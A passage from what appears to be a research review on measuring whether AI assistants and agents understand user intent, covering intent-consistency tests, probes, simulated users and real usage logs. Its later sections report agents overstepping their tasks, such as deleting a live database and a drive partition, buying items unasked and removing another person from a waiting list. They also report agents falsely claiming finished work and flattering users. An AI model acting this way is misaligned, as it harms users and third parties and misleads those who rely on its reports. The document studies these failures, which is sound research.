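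A list can also miss a wrong emphasis. In a smaller experiment, Peng swapped the weights of the most and least important dimensions in the prompt. One model's business reports still scored 0.988 for fidelity, but a separate satisfaction score fell from 3.67 to 2.17.

### Asking for the same thing in different words

An evaluator can test a model's grasp of a request without knowing the right answer, by changing the wording and then changing the request. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turn this into a definition. Let T(p) be the intent behind prompt p, and let π(· | p) be the probabilities of all the answers the model might give. The model understands intent if, for every pair of prompts p and q:

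- Consistency: if T(p) = T(q), then π(· | p) = π(· | q)
- Sensitivity: if T(p) ≠ T(q), then π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q)

Kunievsky and Evans concede that this may be too strict. A model that tends to answer "3" to one wording of a sum and "three" to another would fail, although no user would mind. They therefore offer two looser versions. In the first, an evaluator starts by deciding which answers count as equivalent. The second is looser still and allows small differences in the probabilities.

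They measure how close a model comes by dividing the variation in its answers into three shares. In this illustration, two models estimate the price of a taxi ride, and each model's answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of $5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer for 5 miles, two wordings | $18 and $22 | $10 and $30 |
| Average answer for 20 miles, two wordings | $58 and $62 | $50 and $70 |
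| Variance due to the request | 93% | 76% |
| Variance due to the wording | 1% | 19% |
| Variance left over | 6% | 5% |

Both models give average estimates of $20 and $60, but a user of Model B could get a very different price by rephrasing the question.

For the real test, GPT-4.1 wrote 24 estimation questions on subjects such as transport, health and personal finance, each with 12 sets of values. The researchers produced ten wordings of each question by translating it through several languages and back into English. They collected 1.77 million answers from five Llama and Gemma models. Changes in the request explained about 20 per cent of the variance in answers for the two smallest models and about 50 per cent for the other three.

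The three larger models also reacted more to wording. The small models would look better if measured only by the ratio between the first two shares, because they hardly reacted to either kind of change and most of their variation was random. All five models are now well behind the best models, so the method is more useful than the scores.

Even the looser definitions have problems. The sensitivity condition requires different answers whenever the intents differ, but a plain yes may be the right answer to both "Can I still get dinner at nine?" and "Can I drop off a parcel at nine?" The consistency condition treats wording as irrelevant, but a hurried message may be good evidence that the user wants a short reply.

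The definition also gives every prompt exactly one intent, so it can't represent two users who send the same sentence and want different things. A model that always assumes the user means the consumer market would be perfectly consistent and wrong for every user with enterprise clients. In the experiment, changing the intent meant changing a value in the prompt, such as a distance or an income. The test therefore measures whether a model responds more to the content of a prompt than to its phrasing. It doesn't measure how the model handles what the user left out.

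### Reading the intent inside the model

You can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model missed the user's intent or registered it and did something else. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tries to distinguish these cases with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish two kinds of input using only the model's internal activity.

In Kwon's main test, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. The first part of the message indicates either that they are proud of it and want recognition or that they want blunt criticism, and the last part is always the same. The probe reads the model's activity just before it starts its reply. Kwon trained it on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on an eighth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising words.

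With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right 74 per cent of the time at the sixth layer and 100 per cent at the 24th. A classifier that used only the words of the message scored 48 per cent, no better than chance. The probe also reached 100 per cent on five other models. In a harder version of the test, the person never says what they want, and the model has to infer it from a remark such as "it's a birthday present for my mom" or "it's going in my portfolio". The probe scored 87 to 95 per cent on this version, and the words-only classifier scored 65 per cent.

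The replies were much less reliable. When the person wanted only recognition, Qwen2.5-3B offered unrequested feedback about a third of the time. Two other models did so slightly more often. The remaining three respected the person's wish in 82 to 93 per cent of replies.

Kwon then tested whether the encoded intent could change the reply. Like Riedler and colleagues in their work on ambiguous pictures, Kwon steered the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity. With a pattern derived from a probe at layer 30, Qwen2.5-3B's replies met the wish for recognition 98 per cent of the time instead of 65 per cent. Three people who labelled a sample of the replies confirmed the improvement. None of 48 random patterns of the same strength had as large an effect on feedback, but the strongest fell short by only one reply out of 24.

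These results make it unlikely that the model gave unwanted feedback because it lacked the information, but they don't establish that it understood the person and chose to ignore them. A probe can detect a distinction that the model never uses. At layer 24, where the probe was perfect, steering made no clear difference, so the pattern that changes behaviour is related, but not identical, to the one the probe first detects.

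Steering could also override what the person wanted. When people had asked for criticism, steering cut the share of replies containing any from about 80 per cent to about 10 per cent in two of the models. In a separate test, the probe correctly identified whether someone wanted sympathy or a solution 71 to 86 per cent of the time, but steering worked no better than a random pattern.

A model can encode a user's intent without acting on it, much as a memory system can recall a preference and then not use it. The easiest remedy is similar too. An explicit instruction about what the person wanted raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 65 to 93 per cent, nearly as much as steering did, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent.

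Probes require access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models. The researcher also has to choose the possible intents in advance, so a probe won't find an intent that nobody thought to look for.

### How a simulated user can give away the answer

To test a whole conversation, researchers need someone to play the user, and most of the experiments on changing requests used a language model for this. In the IntentFlux benchmark, Zhang and colleagues planned every change in advance. At each turn, a program picked the next change that made sense, and a model put it into words.

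Such a user can easily leak the answer. In their test with live tools, the user originally restated the final request at the end of the conversation, which made up for the changes of mind and gave the agent the information it was supposed to work out.

A routine check might have missed this leak. Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of the simulated user's messages and found that 96 per cent followed the plan, but they audited only messages that changed the request, and the leak was in the closing messages.

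Leaks can also be less obvious, such as when a simulated user gives every detail at once or phrases everything with unusual precision. *Flipping the Dialogue* attributes much of this to training, because models trained to be helpful assistants write like assistants even when told to play a user.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8b to predict the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. During training they gave it a short summary of the user's goal, without the details, because a model that has the full request tends just to repeat it. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role 39 per cent of the time and UserLM-8b 94 per cent.

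The assistant's score also depended on which model played the user. On maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people did these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the necessary information and was much more likely to add requirements of its own, such as a ban on a particular function. Some of the drop may therefore come from requests that didn't match the intended task.

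### Comparing simulated users with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in customer service. They gave 165 airline and shopping tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all working with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models acting as users, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one.

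The simulated customers were easier to serve. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated users also tended to give more details at once and complain less when something went wrong.

Training UserLM-8b on real chats didn't solve the problem here. On an index of similarity to people, one group of participants scored 92.7 when compared with the others. The best simulated user scored 76.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and UserLM-8b 62.0. UserLM-8b sometimes even introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent did worse with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM-8b's difficulty in following a detailed role. Ordinary assistant models therefore seem to make such tests too easy, while a specialised model can make them harder by playing the user badly.

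The people in this study were also role-playing from the researchers' written description of what to want, so the results don't show how people act when they make a booking for themselves.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) came closer to that in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on a maths problem or document topic of their choice. GPT-4o then played each user, sometimes with a profile of that person's habits and knowledge, and a model rated the assistant. The table shows how well these ratings correlated with human ratings when GPT-4o used the best type of profile for each task.

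| What the ratings describe | Maths | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| A single conversation | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Groups of about 16 conversations | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants overall | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Simulated users are thus much better at predicting an average than at predicting how one person will fare, partly because people differ. When two people used the same assistant for the same document topic, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 42 per cent of cases. The figure for ranking the nine assistants on documents may be low because people rated most of them about equally.

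The profiles gave the simulated users an advantage because GPT-4o had extracted each one from the real conversation that the simulated user was then supposed to reproduce. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversations with its future users.

### When the judge and the user disagree

A model that rates conversations can rank assistants well but still score them too generously. GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations that Dou and colleagues collected correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 to 0.89 across groups. In the customer service study, GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed and how willing people would be to use it again, but slightly underrated how often the agent completed the task.

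Fixed checks are also inconclusive. The customer service benchmark gives a point if the final database matches the expected one. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those that passed. The check can be too strict, for example when a request has more than one valid solution. But participants couldn't see the database, and Zheng and colleagues found that people often miss mistakes. The database check is better evidence of what the agent did, though participants can better judge whether that was what they wanted.

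### Choosing a test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant books the dinners its users have in mind. It could proceed as follows.

1. Decide which failure matters. For a wrong party size, score the booking against a list. If users get different restaurants depending on how they phrase the same request, reword the request. If the assistant keeps to a diet the user has dropped, test whole conversations.
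2. Get the list from the person who wants the dinner, before they see any result. A list that someone else infers from the prompt will leave out exactly what the user left out.
3. Check that the score can detect the failure. Remove the party size from some prompts, or put the wrong number in some bookings, and see whether the score falls. Peng's figures show why this is necessary.
4. When a booking is wrong, repeat the task with the full requirements in a single message. If the assistant now succeeds, the problem lies in how it gathered or tracked the information. If it still fails, try an explicit instruction, and use a probe if the model is open.
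5. For conversations, use at least two simulated users of different kinds, and read some transcripts from beginning to end to look for leaks. If the conclusion depends on which one plays the user, don't rely on either. A company that also trains its assistant on simulated conversations can go further, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does, by training one assistant with each simulated user and having people compare the results.
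6. Have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and check whether the assistants still rank in the same order. With 50 conversations, a success rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, almost as large as the gap between people and the most favourable simulated user. With 200 conversations it is about 6 points.
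7. Report the booking's accuracy, the user's verdict and the model judge's rating separately. An average of the three could hide a polite, efficient conversation that ended with a table for four when six people were coming.

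## What records of real use show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers introduced the problem they wanted to study. If they write a withdrawn requirement into every conversation, they can measure how badly assistants handle it, but they need records of ordinary use to learn how often users withdraw requirements.

Three research teams used logs. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* covers chats with Claude. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected sessions with coding agents, and Zhang, Chao and colleagues compared their Drift-Bench++ test with sessions from a commercial agent platform. Two more teams sorted reports of failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used complaints on Reddit, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used publicly reported incidents.

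| Source | Sample | Who labelled it | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* | 249,834 randomly chosen chats from two weeks in spring 2026 | a language model | friction in 49.7% of chats |
| Baumann and colleagues | almost 18,000 sessions from developers who opted in | language models, chosen for their agreement with human labels | users pushed back in 45.7% of turns |
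| Zhang, Chao and colleagues | 16,596 sessions over ten weeks, each with at least two user messages | two language models | misaligned intent in 23.7% of sessions where both models agreed |
| Mittal and colleagues | 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.1, checked against two researchers on 95 posts | 7.5% of 6,623 reported failures were work outside the task |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 incidents from two public databases | two researchers | the system went beyond the request in 261 incidents |

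### How often something goes wrong

The figure for Claude chats, 49.7 per cent, is the highest, partly because its definition is the widest. The labelling model flagged any "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment", including wrong answers, failed attempts and rounds of clarification. A chat can count even if Claude understood the request but couldn't open a link, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Claude misunderstood people.

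The labels are also hard to check. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them through Clio, its analysis tool, which returned only descriptions and counts for groups of similar chats. Beforehand, the team tried each question on ten chats from a public collection. Claude Haiku 4.5 at first matched the human labels 56 per cent of the time, and the team reworded the questions until it matched them all. This is weak validation, because the team tested the final wording on the same chats it had used for the rewording. Even on fresh chats, a labeller that is right three times in four would get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts.

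For the coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues counted a message as pushback if it corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. With Claude Code, which supplied most of the data, users pushed back in 45.7 per cent of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 per cent. Yet when a language model rated the sessions for success, 87.5 per cent scored at least 50 out of 100. Both results can be true because the average session has about 13 user prompts, and a user can correct an agent several times and still get what they want. A message such as "the tests still fail" may also report a bug in the code even though the agent understood what the user wanted.

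*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, likewise counts only problems that developers visibly corrected or objected to. But it distinguishes what developers explicitly asked for from what they wanted, so an agent can follow the instruction and still be counted as failing.

The production data from Zhang, Chao and colleagues come closest to measuring failures of intent. Their two judges looked for later messages in which the user repaired, revised or changed the original request. They ignored approvals, answers to the agent's questions and ordinary next steps. Misaligned sessions involved more tool calls and received lower quality scores than matched sessions without misalignment.

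The 23.7 per cent still isn't a rate for all use of the platform. The sample excludes sessions with only one user message, in which the agent may have succeeded at once or the user may have given up. It also excludes sessions on which the judges disagreed. If, for example, they disagreed on one session in five, the share among all sampled sessions could be from 19 to 39 per cent.

The judges found all four of Drift-Bench's kinds of fault, along with all four kinds of change in intent. This is good evidence that the categories occur in real use, but not that the list is complete, because judges who sort messages into a fixed set of categories won't discover a new one.

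### Whose fault it is

In the chats with friction, the labelling model traced the problem to the user in 19.4 per cent of cases, to Claude in 38.6 per cent and to both in 42.0 per cent. The user's part was nearly always an underspecified request. Claude's part was mostly a limit on what it could do (28.5 per cent) or a made-up answer (8.3 per cent). In the shared cases, the user left something out and Claude then misread the request. Users therefore left something out in about 61 per cent of the chats with friction, or 30 per cent of all chats.

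Users aren't necessarily to blame for all of these, because the model judged each request after seeing what went wrong. Two people can leave the same details out of a request for a Tokyo itinerary, and only the one who dislikes the assistant's default plan will seem to have underspecified the request. It's also unclear who should have dealt with the missing details, since the assistant could have asked about them.

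Coding agents seldom ask for clarification. Claude Code did so in about 3 per cent of turns, and users pushed back about 15 times for every question it asked. Questions couldn't have prevented every objection, and some would have taken more effort than they saved. Still, the ratio suggests that users find most misunderstandings themselves, after the agent has acted.

Users word their requests more specifically, and have longer conversations, when more depends on the result. The Claude chats averaged 2.74 on a six-point scale of how specific the wording was, where 2 means a general direction without much precision. High-stakes requests scored about a fifth higher than trivial ones, and their conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5. But users did not break high-stakes work into correspondingly smaller steps, so the assistant still had a lot to decide between messages.

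### Why complaints are not failure rates

Mittal and colleagues searched eight Reddit communities about AI agents and coding tools. They excluded complaints that an agent simply wasn't capable of a task and kept those about how it had carried the task out. Only 4,367 posts, or 2.7 per cent, described such a failure, and some described several. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 kinds, including these:

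| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported work it had not done | 10.3% |
| Took on work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

The number of complaints about a failure depends on how often it happens, how often users notice it and how many of them post about it, so a six-to-one ratio of complaints doesn't show that agents overstep the task six times as often as they ask needlessly. Suppose that in a million tasks, agents ask a needless question 50,000 times and overstep 10,000 times. If one needless question in 1,000 leads to a post, and three oversteps in 100 do, Reddit will have 50 complaints about questions and 300 about overstepping, six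 times as many, even though agents overstepped less often.

To test whether complaints reflect experience, the researchers showed 73 frequent users of agents written examples of the failures and asked which ones they had encountered, with 14 to 17 people judging each kind. Ranking the failures by how many people had encountered them gave almost no correlation with their ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Excessive flattery or apology had happened to 13 of 16 people, yet it made up 1.3 per cent of the Reddit reports, and nobody mentioned it when asked to recall a failure without prompting. Only one of 14 people had seen an agent expose private information, which made up 2.5 per cent of the reports. These answers aren't failure rates either, since someone who has met a problem once counts the same as someone who meets it daily.

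Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent in 18 months. Agents may have become better at following them, but the share would also have fallen if users had started complaining more about cost.

Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat coding sessions. On Reddit, false reports of completed work make up 10.3 per cent of the failures. The categories differ somewhat, but even if they were identical, both figures could be right, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of failures.

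Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that their counts describe the public record, not how common each failure is. They found a "boundary violation" in 38 per cent of incidents, far more than the 7.5 per cent on Reddit, partly because their category is broader. It includes a case in which an image tool lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Of the 261 cases, 170 involved systems that did little on their own. The incidents also attracted public attention, so dramatic failures are probably more likely to be included.

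Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed well on every category (0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect). But when they checked 280 records that the search had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure types is more reliable than the counts.

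### What the laboratory gets right and what it leaves out

Both the logs and the experiments show that requests often lack something the assistant needs, that agents seldom ask about it, and that agents sometimes go beyond what they were asked to do. The 19.2 per cent out-of-scope rate in AuthorizationBench came from tasks designed to tempt agents, but agents behaved in much the same way in the reported incidents, which happened in real use. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, for example, it bought a dozen for about $31.

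Changes of mind seem rarer in real coding sessions than in tests built around such changes. Baumann and colleagues had a model assign each session one type of user. The "mind changer", who redirects the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6 per cent of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0 per cent of the rest. Both are below the roughly 14 per cent at which, by the earlier calculation, the gains from one kind of training models to handle changing requests would offset its losses on single messages. However, each session gets only one label, so a user who mostly corrected details and changed their mind once would probably count as a "nitpicker". The share of sessions with at least one revision must be higher, perhaps much higher.

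Real users are also less polite than most simulated ones. The labelling model classed 81.5 per cent of the Claude users as blunt, meaning they gave commands without softening them, and 5.6 per cent as polite.

Some failures in the records hardly appear in the experiments described earlier. The most common complaint on Reddit is about an agent that keeps running without making progress. Many tests, including the one by Tack and colleagues, can't measure this because they stop the agent after a fixed number of tool calls, whereas a real user goes on losing time and money. Mittal and colleagues found 214 papers, benchmarks, workshops and other research items on their 23 kinds of failure, but only 20 dealt with agents that act for a user and are judged by that user's expectations.

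The incidents also include harm to people who never used the agent. While exploring a booking service, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. A fidelity score would not count that loss, because the other member wasn't the user.

Permissions, like requirements, can become outdated. Microsoft Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. A test confined to one conversation could not detect this mistake.

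### How users repair a misunderstanding

When friction arose in a Claude chat, users corrected the problem directly in 49.7 per cent of cases, for example by pasting in missing text. They reworded the request in 22.3 per cent and restarted within the same chat in 0.8 per cent. The model that labelled these responses also classified whether the friction led to progress.

Direct correction succeeded 61.8 per cent of the time, and asking clarifying questions 67.1 per cent. Challenging Claude's reasoning was the most successful specific strategy, at 81.5 per cent. Rewording was less reliable. About 20 per cent of attempts to fix the language of a request made no progress, as did 40 per cent of those in which the user removed an image and tried again.

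This fits the information-theoretic argument from the single-prompt case, since a correction gives the assistant new information and a paraphrase may not. But the comparison isn't a fair test of the two strategies, because people who can see exactly what is wrong will correct it, and those who can't may rephrase for lack of another option.

Users correct some misunderstandings without mentioning them in the conversation. Before saving code to their projects, the developers in SWE-chat deleted about 30 per cent of what the agents had written. Part of that was probably experimental code that nobody meant to keep, but a developer who deletes an unwanted function without telling the agent has also corrected a misunderstanding.

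Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants what they would do differently in the longer term after each failure. The most common answer, at 36 per cent, was to change the agent's instructions. People also wanted to restrict an agent's permissions after it overstepped. After an agent gave a false report, they wanted to check its work by hand. One participant discarded everything the agent had done, redid the fix personally and now reads every change before accepting it.

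People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions, while those who had experienced one preferred new instructions and manual checks. The researchers see this preference as pragmatic. It may also be a mistake in some cases, because compaction can remove an instruction but not a permission restriction.

Other actions leave the user no chance to respond. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 60 incidents in which someone could see the failure but had no useful opportunity to stop it, and 54 of those involved highly autonomous agents. In one, a coding agent running in Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Some damage also can't be repaired. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, so attempts to recover the files largely failed.

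### What a log can reveal about intent

The most representative of these samples is one of the hardest to inspect. The researchers who studied the 249,834 Claude chats could not read any of them. Zhang, Chao and colleagues worked with individual sessions but could not release them. They also did not disclose how the platform determined what each user wanted.

The SWE-chat data are public, so anyone can check the labels, but they come from open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions. The collection omits images that users attached, so a request such as "make it look like this" appears without the image it refers to. It may also miss sessions that people abandoned. The average success score was 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were missing because users had abandoned them, and those sessions scored zero.

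Even complete session logs would not show what users wanted but didn't write. The platform's records list "implicit" intents, but someone inferred these requirements from the context, so they are mostly public intent. If a user had a private requirement, never mentioned it and didn't notice that the result failed to meet it, the session looks like a success.

Objections are an unreliable sign of error in the other direction too. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered no clarifying questions declined to accept 61 per cent of faulty answers as they stood, but also 39 per cent of correct ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that coding users behaved the same way. If q is the share of the agent's replies that are faulty, then

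share of turns with an objection = 0.61q + 0.39(1 − q)

A small change in what counts as an objection would make the agent look far worse. An objection rate of 45.7 per cent would mean that 30 per cent of replies were faulty. Counting interruptions as objections raises the rate to 50.2 per cent and the estimate of faulty replies to 51 per cent.

Mittal and colleagues suggest that products let users flag unexpected behaviour as it happens and share records that pair the user's expectations with the agent's actions. Flags would help with problems that users notice but don't bother to discuss. Catching problems that users don't notice would still require a list of what they wanted, written before they saw the result.
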